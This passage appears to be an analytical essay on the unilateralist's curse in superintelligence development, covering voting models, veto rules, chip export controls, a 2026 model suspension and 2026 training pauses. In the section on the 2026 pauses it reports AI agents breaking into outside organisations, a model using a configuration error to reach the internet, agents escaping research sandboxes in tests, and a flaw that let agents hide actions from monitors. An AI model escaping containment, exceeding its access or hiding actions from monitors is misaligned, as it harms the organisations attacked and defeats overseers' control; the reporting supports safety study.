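The curse depends on developers acting on their own estimates without considering what the others know. Petersen, in the forum essay *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, argues that rational actors would not behave like this, even if they could not communicate.

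The argument comes from research on juries. If a jury must be unanimous to convict, a juror's vote matters only when all the others vote guilty. A juror with doubts may reason that so many people are unlikely to be wrong, and vote guilty too. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed that a unanimity rule can therefore lead juries to convict many innocent people and acquit many guilty ones, and that larger juries may convict more innocent people.

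Petersen applies this reasoning to scientists who could each publish a dangerous discovery, and it also applies to developers. Suppose that a launch is equally likely to be good or bad, that each of five developers gets a private hint that is right 75% of the time, and that developer A's hint is favourable. If everyone follows their hints, A's choice matters only when the other four hints are unfavourable. One of those cancels A's, and the remaining three make the odds 27 to 1 that the launch is bad. A should therefore hold back despite its favourable hint. This means that everyone following their own hint is not an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody can do better by changing only their own.

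But if every developer reasons this way and holds back, A learns nothing about the others' hints from their restraint, so it should trust its own hint after all. Developers can escape this circle by randomising. In the equilibrium Petersen describes, a developer with an unfavourable hint never launches, and one with a favourable hint launches with a probability that is about 14.5% when there are 15 developers.

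The table below compares this equilibrium with other rules, again for 15 developers whose hints are 75% accurate. The percentages are illustrative calculations from Petersen's set-up.

| Rule | Bad launch goes ahead | Good launch never happens |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own hint | 98.7% | almost never |
| Each randomises, as in the equilibrium | 42.6% | 17.7% |
| One developer decides for all | 25% | 25% |
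| Majority vote | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Rational developers avoid the worst of the curse. As more developers join, the chance of a bad launch approaches certainty if they all follow their hints, but levels off at about 42% if they all randomise. That limit depends heavily on how accurate the hints are, and is about 24% when they are 90% accurate.

Still, 15 rational developers who can't coordinate are wrong about 30% of the time on average, while a single developer following its own hint is wrong 25% of the time. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proves that the best strategy identical well-meaning actors can share without communicating is an equilibrium. No actor can improve on it alone, so careful individual reasoning can't close the gap. He adds that they could plausibly do better if someone gave them different roles. The simplest way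 to do that is to choose one developer to decide for everybody.

*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) finds that if jurors can communicate, or if a split jury leads to a mistrial, there are general conditions under which voting honestly is an equilibrium.

Petersen cites some evidence that real people reason like this. In jury experiments, individuals adjusted their votes as the theory predicts, although the theory predicted the verdicts of whole groups less well. In a study of federal auctions, firms avoided the winner's curse impressively well. But those firms could learn from earlier auctions. Nobody has practice at launching superintelligence, and a developer that gets it badly wrong will not get to apply the lesson to a second launch.

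### The objection from history

Much of what people now regard as progress came from people who ignored their peers. In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas admit that their principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the view that the Earth goes round the Sun. They call this embarrassing. The published version drops Galileo but keeps Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't.

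The forum essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes the objection further. It adds Ignaz Semmelweis, Harriet Tubman and Stanislav Petrov to the list, and argues that people already conform far too much, out of loyalty, fear of punishment or habit, so a general principle of conformity would be another obstacle to progress. It also argues that in the few areas that call for special caution, such as weapons, the dangers are widely understood and well-meaning people acting alone are at most a minor factor.

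Bostrom and colleagues offer several answers. People may remember the dissidents who were right and forget those who were wrong. Ellsberg might have won the vote if it had included the American public. And the curse can be real even if it has done more good than harm so far, because it may have offset excessive deference to authority. They suggest that scientists have won honours for originality since the Enlightenment, so there may now be less deference to offset. The 2013 version adds that centuries of successful innovation may partly reflect luck. If the outcomes were connected, they may amount to a single bet on science that happened to succeed, which would be weaker evidence for acting alone than it appears.

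The 2013 version concedes that the answer about deference can also count against the principle, because if people are still too timid, correcting only for the curse would make things worse. That is a good reason not to apply the principle to every new idea, but a much weaker reason not to apply it to superintelligence. Other astronomers could have corrected Galileo if he had been wrong, whereas a mistaken launch of superintelligence might not be correctable. Petrov's case also gives little support to people who want to launch. In 1983 the Soviet officer judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm and did not report an attack.

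The essay's claim about weapons is also doubtful, because a well-meaning man acting alone on a mistaken estimate was more than a minor factor in the development of the atomic bomb. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. He correctly guessed that others could discover the same thing, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, and this started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after deciding that he had overestimated the German threat.

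### How well AI developers fit the model

The model fits AI best in that any company that builds superintelligence could launch it even if its rivals object. Few companies are trying to build it, but the curse is already strong with four or five actors.

The assumption that errors are independent fits developers less well. They read the same research, hire from the same pool of people and test their systems in similar ways, so they probably make some of the same mistakes. If half of the variation in their errors is common to all of them, the chance of the bad launch with five developers falls from 57.8% to about 41%, because they behave more like a single actor. But the chance that a majority gets it wrong rises from 3.1% to about 11%. Shared errors therefore weaken both the curse and its best remedy, majority decision. If every developer made exactly the same error, both chances would be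 15.9%.

The model also assumes that a launch is worth the same whoever makes it, which few developers seem to believe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which each side trusts its own safety work more than its rival's, and finds that those who fear a catastrophe most then have the strongest reason to hurry. This is a different problem from the unilateralist's curse, although the paper presents it as the same one. In the curse, a launch happens because one developer overestimates its value, whereas two frightened rivals could agree completely about how bad the race is and still run it. Rotblat's fear of a German bomb is partly an example of this second problem. Another is the reasoning of Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, who takes part because he believes superintelligence would arrive even without him, according to *An International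 Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

The same paper gives a reason to doubt that builders are simply the people with the lowest estimates of the danger. It quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying there is a 10–25% chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom the paper cites as evidence of the danger, said 20%. Amodei has not overlooked the risk, but he may expect larger benefits or trust his own company more than its competitors.

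The model of the unilateralist's curse assumes that everyone wants what is best for humanity, but a developer that launches for profit or power won't hold back on learning that its estimate of the common good is too high. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models laboratories that compete for a prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. When the paper removes competition for the prize first, more than 90% of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and coordinated laboratories disappears. This result is not a measurement of real companies, and it depends on setting the model's sensitivity to competition so that racing laboratories spend half of their computing power on research. If it is roughly right, though, honest disagreement about V explains only a small part of the danger, and advising developers to correct their estimates would do little about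 the rest.

Where honest disagreement does matter, institutions can often manage it. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) argues that a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that might have side effects should pass it on, even if her rivals would not, because later stages of testing exist to catch such problems. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three categories. Ten years later, an agreement between the White House and leading AI companies provides for safety controls and audits, but *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* points out that it sets no penalties and does not address how fast the companies develop. A developer in A's position can't rely on a later stage of testing to stop an unsafe system, so it would have to ask its rivals for a vote or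 hold back on its own.

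## The curse in reverse, when one actor can veto

If every developer had to consent before any of them could launch, A's optimism would be harmless. The danger would come from C, who would block a launch based on an estimate of −2.0, even if the other four were right to want it. Bostrom and colleagues count such veto cases, in which one actor can "spoil" an initiative, as part of the unilateralist's curse.

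Their first example comes from Norse mythology. Hel, who rules the underworld, promised to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world wept for him. Everything did except the giantess Þökk, so Baldr remained in the underworld. Other examples include a rehearsal that needs the whole cast and a treaty that takes effect only once every signatory has ratified it. On the United Nations Security Council, any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. The Soviet Union used this power in the early years to keep new members out of the organisation. In 2011 the United States vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements, arguing that it would impede peace talks.

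Bostrom and colleagues describe these cases as "formally equivalent to the original unilateralist curse, with merely the sign reversed." The equivalence holds mathematically, but it leaves out several things that matter for AI.

### The same numbers the other way round

Suppose a launch would be worth +1 to humanity, five actors each hold a veto, and their errors follow the same bell curve as before. Each actor blocks the launch if it estimates the value to be below zero, which happens with probability F(−1), or 15.9%. All five let the launch go ahead only 42.2% of the time, so at least one wrongly blocks it 57.8% of the time. If five developers could each launch alone, a launch worth −1 would also go ahead 57.8% of the time.

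The two figures match because multiplying every estimate by −1 turns one case into the other. A true value of +1 becomes −1, and every veto becomes a decision to launch. The errors keep the same distribution as long as overestimates are as common and as large as underestimates. If people miss dangers more often than they imagine them, the structure is still the same but the two percentages differ.

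The power to launch alone and the power to veto alone are the two ends of a range. The table shows what happens in between, again with illustrative figures.

| Approvals needed from five actors | Bad launch (V = −1) goes ahead | Good launch (V = +1) is stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (anyone can launch) | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 0.28% |
| 3 (majority) | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 0.28% | 18.1% |
| 5 (anyone can veto) | 0.01% | 57.8% |

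In the model, every veto is an honest mistake, but some of the examples fit this poorly. In the medieval Icelandic telling, people suspected that Þökk was Loki in disguise, the trickster god who had arranged Baldr's death. Bostrom and colleagues admit that some Security Council vetoes reflect national interests. A veto holder who wants the project to fail won't reconsider after hearing that everyone else's estimate is positive.

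### What a careful veto holder would assume

An honest veto holder should reconsider before blocking a launch. Its veto changes the outcome only if all the other veto holders approve, so it should judge the launch's value as if they all do. That means assuming its own view is the most pessimistic in the group.

The thresholds are the same as in the launching case, but with the sign reversed. With two veto holders, neither should block unless its estimate is below −0.54, and with four the threshold is −1. Each can accept a negative estimate because the others' decision not to block is evidence in favor of the launch. Armstrong gives a simpler version of the same advice, which is that each actor should raise its estimate of a project's benefit when many actors could each block it.

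In the opening example, B, C and E have negative estimates, so if all five developers held vetoes, these three would each naively use one. The corrected threshold for five developers is a little below −1, so B (−0.6) and E (−0.1) should let the launch go ahead and only C (−2.0) should block it. The five estimates average −0.3, so in this case C's veto would produce the outcome the pooled evidence supports.

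The correction depends on how many others could also block. A sole regulator has no other veto holders whose failure to block would be evidence, so it has no reason to discount its own doubts in this way. A campaigner who lobbies for a ban, as C does, has no veto and must persuade a majority of legislators. A majority vote already corrects most individual mistakes.

Veto holders can also defer too much, as jurors can when a verdict must be unanimous, and they could then allow a dangerous system to launch. When four of them use the corrected threshold, the chance that none of them vetoes the bad launch rises from 0.06% to 6.3%.

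### Where the equivalence stops

The model gives equal weight to a bad launch and a missed good one. Suppose instead that a bad launch loses more than a good one gains. The two kinds are equally likely, and everyone still votes to launch if their own estimate is positive. In the table, a majority vote is the best rule until the loss is about five times the gain. Above that, requiring four approvals out of five is better. Giving everyone a veto becomes the best rule only when the loss is about 150 times the gain.

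That sounds like an extreme ratio, but extinction is an extreme loss. Take Carlsmith's background risk of 0.1% a year, and assume that safe AI would remove it and that a bad launch would certainly end humanity. A wrongful veto that lasts one year then costs about a thousandth of the future, while a wrongful launch costs all of it. The ratio is 1,000, and giving everyone a veto is best. If the veto lasts a century it costs about a tenth of the future, so the ratio is about 10 and four approvals should be enough. A permanent veto could cost nearly as much as extinction, in which case a majority should decide. The case for letting one frightened actor stop everybody is therefore much stronger when the stop is brief. (Voters who took the stakes into account would already be slower to approve, which weakens the case for individual vetoes at every ratio.)

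The model also covers only one decision, but real projects can be proposed again after a refusal, and a veto holder has to refuse every time to prevent a launch. Suppose each of five developers can launch alone, a launch is worth −1, and the developers make fresh, independent estimates in each of three rounds. The chance that somebody launches rises from 57.8% in one round to 92.5% over all three.

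Repeated proposals also weaken vetoes. If five actors can each veto a launch worth +1, the chance that it is blocked every time falls from 57.8% with one proposal to 19.4% with three. This helps good launches go ahead, but it helps bad ones too. A single regulator who correctly refuses a launch worth −1 84.1% of the time has a 40.4% chance of approving it at least once in three independent applications, and an 82% chance in ten.

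The rounds won't be fully independent. If the same officials see the same evidence, they will mostly repeat their judgement, and three rounds will differ little from one. New staff, new tests or a new government make the rounds more independent, and all three are likely over several years.

The last difficulty is that one event can be both a launch and a veto. Suppose the five developers consider a pact under which nobody launches. The pact needs all five to keep to it, so any of them can spoil it by launching. A's launch can then be described either as undertaking the machine or as vetoing the pact. The mathematics applies equally well to both descriptions, so it can't show whether launching or vetoing is the more dangerous power. A veto over launches restrains developers, but people who want to stop AI should be careful which vetoes they ask for, because a veto over a pact leaves developers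 free to launch.

### Unanimity in Polish politics and in economics

The best-known case of a universal veto is the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth's liberum veto, which let a single deputy end a session of parliament and cancel everything it had passed. A deputy first used it to break up a session in 1652. Over the next century this became so common that only one parliament passed any laws during the reign of Augustus III (1734–1763). Neighbouring powers bribed deputies to use the veto. The constitution of 1791 abolished it, but by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided up the whole country.

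Honest error explains only part of this. A unanimity rule also makes obstruction easier, because an outsider needs to bribe only one person. If each veto holder has, for illustration, a 5% chance of being open to a bribe, the chance that at least one is open to it is 23% among five holders and above 99% among a hundred. Actors who face a veto for long enough tend to look for a procedure without one. Before 1791, Poles got around the veto by forming "confederations", whose parliaments decided by majority.

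A version of the problem occurs with property. In *The Tragedy of the Anticommons* (1998), the legal scholar Michael Heller asked why many Moscow shops stood empty after the fall of communism while traders sold goods from metal kiosks outside. Several agencies and organisations held different rights over each shop, and a trader needed all of them to agree. Heller called such a resource an anticommons, the reverse of a commons like an overfished sea, where too many people may fish and nobody can exclude anyone.

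James Buchanan and Yong Yoon turned this into a model in *Symmetric Tragedies* (2000), using the example of a car park. If N people can fill it freely, each ignores the crowding that they cause for others. If a driver needs a ticket from each of N owners, each owner ignores the business that a high price loses for the rest. Let Q be the share of the car park in use, and suppose that the value of a space falls steadily from 1 when the car park is empty to 0 when it is full. Total value is then Q × (1 − Q), which is highest when the car park is half full. The free users fill N/(N + 1) of it, while the owners' prices leave only 1/(N + 1) in use. Both produce a total value of

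N / (N + 1)²

With five users or five owners, the car park provides 5/36, compared with the best possible 9/36. Overuse and underuse waste the same amount, four ninths of what it could provide.

This closely resembles the reversed unilateralist's curse, but the cause is different. Nobody in the car park has misjudged anything, so sharing information would not help, but combining the separate rights under one owner would. If companies or governments each demand something in return for letting AI go ahead, telling them to be humble about their estimates will do little.

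### Chips and the machines that make them

The strongest candidates for a veto over AI are in the chip industry. Advanced AI needs huge numbers of specialised chips, and the most advanced factories print them using extreme ultraviolet light, with machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of the leading AI chips. A developer who wants the best hardware therefore depends on a chain of several firms, and on the governments that can block their exports.

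A veto works better on hardware than on software. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, because inspectors can track equipment by serial number. A lithography machine is the size of a bus and needs the manufacturer's engineers to keep it running, whereas a thief can copy a trained model onto a few disks.

If ASML stopped all sales, nobody could replace it quickly. That would come close to a veto over new factories for the most advanced chips, but the millions of AI chips already in use would keep running, and researchers could still find ways to get more out of them. ASML shows no sign of wanting to do this, so in practice governments hold the veto.

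The Dutch and American governments have restricted exports selectively. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, and the US Commerce Department has blocked sales of advanced chips to China. Chinese firms have responded by making fairly advanced chips on older machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of its own extreme ultraviolet machine, although it had not yet produced working chips. Chinese developers can also rent computing power in other countries. The restrictions therefore delay China, perhaps for a long time, but they aren't a veto on AI as such, since American developers can still buy the same chips.

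### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the United States government showed that it could cut off the whole world's access to a finished AI system within hours. On June 9 Anthropic had released two versions of the same model: Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer and was for a small group of trusted partners working on defence against cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the Commerce Department sent a letter on June 12 ordering the company to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

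The government used its power over exports. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). It had used such letters before to stop chip sales to China, but never to control access to an AI model. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that these letters don't require sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). One department could therefore block the model without the agreement of the others, and Bostrom and colleagues recommend the most caution in this situation.

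The department's authority to do this is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, yet restricted foreigners from every country. The law on exports inside the United States also covers only the "release" of a technology, typically its source code. A person who types a question into Fable receives an answer but never sees the model's code or its weights, the learned numbers that make it work. The department could reply that rivals can train a copy on the answers, but the same rules exclude compiled software from this kind of export, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. A lawsuit filed on June 23 challenges the order on these grounds.

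The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Researchers at Amazon had found a way round some of Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the method could help produce a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused either to fix the problem or to withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only minor weaknesses, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same ones. If Anthropic is right, the veto was wrongful, as in the mirror case. Anthropic has a stake in the results of its own tests, though it says that government researchers also judged both its old and new safeguards to be extraordinarily strong.

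Anthropic also objected more generally that it believes no developer can make a model completely resistant to such tricks, so nobody could release anything if one narrow success were enough to justify a recall. This objection is about the threshold for a veto. The company accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe systems, but wants a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

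The department lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and users regained access on July 1. By then Anthropic had promised the government earlier access to future models and had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless requests. The suspension therefore delayed one company's product. Anthropic's older models and its competitors' systems stayed available throughout, and the order did not require Anthropic to stop developing its next model.

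The delay still had effects beyond those 18 days. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that OpenAI limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, to partners the administration had approved. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the government's voluntary scheme for testing models before release. Once someone has used a veto, it can influence developers without being used again. But the letter came three days after Fable's release. That was soon enough for a model whose risks come from its users, but it would be too late to stop a superintelligence that became uncontrollable on the first day.

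### Treaties and the conditions for starting again

A licensing law would give a government a firmer veto than a surprise letter, but only over developers within its reach. To stop everyone, governments would need a treaty, and a treaty veto usually lets a country block restraint rather than development. If a ban on superintelligence needs every major power to ratify it, any one of them can block it. The 1996 treaty to ban all nuclear tests cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it. Several, including the United States and China, have not, so it is still not in force thirty years later.

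The drafters could let a ban take effect among whichever countries join. No country could then veto the treaty, but any country that stayed outside and had enough chips could launch advanced AI. Refusing to join can therefore block a universal treaty but not the launch of AI. Once a ban is in force, however, the rules for ending it could give one country a real veto over launching.

The 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute makes broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in the conditions for lifting its proposed prohibition. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, said it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. Whether he is right depends on how hard the conditions are to meet.

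The organisers have not given a number for "broad", and a small difference could matter a lot. Suppose 100 experts independently judge a launch whose true value is +1, and each has an 84.1% chance of correctly approving it. If 80 of them must approve, the launch passes about 89% of the time, but if 90 must approve, it passes only 6.5% of the time. In this example a bare majority would hardly ever be wrong, so a higher threshold only blocks good launches. Real experts share some of their errors, which is a reason to require more than a majority. But a rule that lets about a tenth of them block a launch comes close to giving the most pessimistic experts a veto.

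The condition also refers only to safety. An expert who thinks that superintelligence has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and that waiting is even more dangerous, would favour a launch but could not honestly say that developers will build it safely. The condition therefore gives full weight to transition risk and none to the risk reduction forgone by waiting. The second condition, public buy-in, might take that forgone reduction into account, since voters can care about cures as well as dangers. They currently favour the ban. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by thezvi, reports that in the organisers' own polling 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo.

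For now the two conditions bind nobody, and politicians are only beginning to propose laws. Miotti writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence on September 8, 2026, and that Senator Sanders and Representative Casar have announced one in the United States. If a ban with these conditions became law and countries enforced it everywhere, the people who decided whether there was a consensus would have nearly a true veto. The ban would continue until both conditions were met, so supporters of a launch would have to assemble the majority, and a minority of doubtful experts could keep the ban in place by staying unconvinced.

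## When one developer's refusal delays the technology

A developer that can't block its rivals can still refuse to build. The effect depends on whether the developer is replaceable, meaning that someone else would soon build much the same thing. If developer A is four months ahead of the next one and stops, humanity gets superintelligence four months later from a different company. Safety researchers gain that time, people who are dying now wait that much longer for a cure, and everyone is exposed to the next developer's mistakes instead of A's.

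### What a refusal buys

A simple formula combines these effects:

gain from refusing = L × (a − b) − c

*L* is A's lead in years. In each year of delay, safety research reduces AI risk by *a* percentage points, while humanity faces *b* percentage points of background risk that safe AI would have prevented. The last term, *c*, is the extra risk if the next developer is less careful than A.

Suppose that a is 1 point a year and b is 0.1. A four-month lead is then worth 0.3 points. Refusing lowers the total risk by that much if the next developer is as careful as A, but raises it by 0.7 points if the next developer is one point riskier. The table gives the gain for other leads, again with illustrative figures.

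| A's lead | Next developer equally careful | Half a point riskier | One point riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | +0.1 | −0.4 | −0.9 |
| 4 months | +0.3 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| 1 year | +0.9 | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| 2 years | +1.8 | +1.3 | +0.8 |

With a short lead, the effect of refusing depends almost entirely on c, and A has to make its own estimate of c. Suppose A and its closest rival each believe the other is one point riskier. They can't both be right, but whichever is ahead will conclude that refusing would raise the risk by 0.7 points. If they are equally careful, the leader's refusal would lower the risk somewhat. If the rival is one point safer, A's refusal would lower it by 1.3 points.

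The formula also assumes that humanity faces only one dangerous launch, either A's or the next developer's. But A's success might not stop the next developer from launching too, and Carlsmith points out that one developer's safety work could fail where another's succeeds. Suppose A's launch has a 10% chance of killing everyone and the next developer's has an independent 11% chance. The total risk is about 20% if both launch, but 11% if A refuses. A's launch would then add to the risk, so the fact that a rival will launch anyway is no reason for A to launch as well.

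A could reply that its own safe system would protect people from the rival's. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that well-directed AI will probably be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. In this example, though, A's launch would lower the total risk only if its system removed more than about 90% of the danger from the second launch. A superintelligence might manage that, but A would then be claiming much more than that it is a little more careful than its rivals.

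### Spending a lead or giving it up

The formula applies to a developer that drops out of the race. A developer that instead burns its lead, in Carlsmith's sense, delays but still launches first. This gives it the benefit of the delay without exposing anyone to a less careful successor, so a developer that intends to launch at all should normally prefer it.

The difficulty is knowing when to stop waiting. In the example with a riskier successor, A's gain grows to 0.3 points over four months, but becomes a loss of 0.7 if A waits a day longer and the rival launches first. If A knows only that its lead is equally likely to be two months or six, waiting two months gains 0.15 points for certain. Waiting four months leads to an expected loss of almost 0.3, because half the time the rival has already launched. A developer that is unsure of its lead can safely wait only as long as it is confident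 the lead will last. Carlsmith adds that if everyone races to gain a lead they can later use for safety, they may not end up with much of a lead.

A company that drops out no longer has to keep up with competitors, so it can put more of its people and money into safety research and publish the results, though it will no longer have the most advanced systems to study. If the next developer used this research and its launch became 0.7 points safer as a result, the loss in the example would disappear.

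A refusal can also cause a longer delay than the lead itself. Amodei concedes that when his company is ahead, it "accelerates the field". Suppose A would finish in 24 months and the runner-up in 28. Without A to copy and compete with, the runner-up might take longer. For A's refusal to break even against a successor that is one point riskier, the runner-up would have to take about 37 months, a third longer than planned. It could also go the other way, if the runner-up hires A's engineers and finishes early. (A refusal that persuades rivals to stop as well would be worth far more.)

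### How long the leads are

Published measurements suggest that leads are short. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best models anyone can download trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. The estimate is based on the test scores of released models, so it is only a rough guide to who could launch a superintelligence first. Companies have unreleased systems, and their rivals can't easily tell how good those are.

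Carlsmith uses a different measurement to estimate how long a paused leader would stay ahead. A 2024 study he cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years. Within the study's margin of error, the halving time could be between 5 and 14 months, so the rival might need between 17 and 47 months. Carlsmith also notes that progress could slow during a pause, because researchers would have less computing power for experiments, or speed up as AI takes over more of the research.

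These two figures apply to different rivals. If one company drops out, the companies just behind it have similar computing power and may need only weeks or months to catch up. The rivals of a whole country that stops are other countries, which may be further behind because of export controls on chips.

People who defend building often confuse one company stopping with a whole country stopping. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits "or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers." But if Anthropic stopped, the companies best placed to replace it would include OpenAI and Google, which are also American. The danger from authoritarian powers is therefore a much stronger reason against the United States stopping on its own than against one American company stopping, unless the other American companies would stop too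 or couldn't stay ahead of authoritarian powers without it.

The two halves of Amodei's sentence also weaken each other. Anthropic's refusal deprives humanity of very little if somebody else would soon build the same AI, and it doesn't hand AI to anyone if nobody else would. A critic of refusing can give some weight to each possibility, but can't count the full harm from both.

### The pauses of 2026

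In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both paused parts of their work for safety reasons. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models the company planned to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during tests, and it too paused some of its riskier training environments during the summer.

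In September, a research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company paused training of its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI also halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In November, Anthropic postponed the training of its next model. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no particular incident prompted the delay.

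| Company | What it held back | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for its latest models meant for release | Two weeks in the summer |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on August 18 |
| Anthropic | Riskier training environments | Several weeks in the summer |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days, until October 1 |
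| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended, from September 28 |
| Anthropic | Start of training for its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

All of these are cases of burning a lead, or at least time, since neither company has dropped out. Not all of their rivals stopped with them. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that Anthropic kept releasing models in the months before its November announcement, including updates to Fable and Mythos. At the illustrative rates above, a six-week delay by the leading developer is worth about 0.1 points. A delay by a company in second place doesn't postpone the most advanced AI, although it may make that company's own system safer.

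The September pause produced more than the average rate would suggest. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its closed research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet. The company repaired these flaws before it resumed training, but 11 days were not enough to establish that everything was secure. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses in a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups have not verified this. All of these repairs help to contain today's models, so they are only weak evidence about how quickly a pause would lower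 the risk from superintelligence.

The pauses also reduced the risk of break-ins by the developers' own agents. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. If OpenAI had kept those agents offline, there is no reason to think that another company's agents would have attacked the same organisations instead. A developer can therefore be fully responsible for its agents' break-ins even if another company would invent superintelligence in its place.

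Some of the new safety measures slow development permanently. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it checks. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to help with research on later ones. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that its safety requirements slow releases. A company can keep up such measures for years if they delay it by less than its lead over competitors, whereas a long pause uses up the lead all at once.

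### Anthropic's case for taking part

Anthropic had pledged to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that pledge in February 2026 when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for developing more dangerous models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

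The formula gives some support to this argument from replaceability. A company with a one-month lead and a riskier rival does more harm than good by dropping out. The new policy still allows Anthropic to pause, and in November the company chose to delay its next model. But outsiders can't rely on a choice the way they can rely on a promise. If every company promised to pause only when it was well ahead, at most one company would ever have to pause, and nobody would have to in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

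Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a related complaint about the summer's pauses. He told Fortune (2026) that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of each company deciding as it goes along. He also thought the companies had not yet used the extra time to put serious preventive controls in place.

Besides arguing that Anthropic is replaceable, Amodei claims that it lowers the overall risk from AI compared with a world without it, because other companies copy its safety practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top". As evidence, he says that when recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies soon take more interest in that practice. If he is right, developers would be less careful in a world without Anthropic, which makes c larger and strengthens the case against refusal.

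The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this happens but doubts it is enough. Anthropic's presence encourages rivals to race towards both superintelligence and better safety, and thezvi thinks even Anthropic's standards are badly inadequate. A company that makes its rivals slightly more careful but much faster could easily raise the total risk. At the illustrative rates above, making the next developer half a point safer is worth about as much as seven months of delay.

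Amodei notes that a company can influence others without being in the lead, though less powerfully. His argument therefore supports a careful company that stays near the frontier better than one that advances it. Someone who accepts the argument should want Anthropic to use up most of any lead it gains.

Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. A company that relied purely on the replaceability argument would keep building as long as it thought its own attempt was slightly less likely to end in disaster than the next company's, even if it expected both to fail. Amodei's promise is more reassuring than that, but thezvi sees no explanation of how Anthropic would find out that it should stop.

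### Whether being replaceable is an excuse

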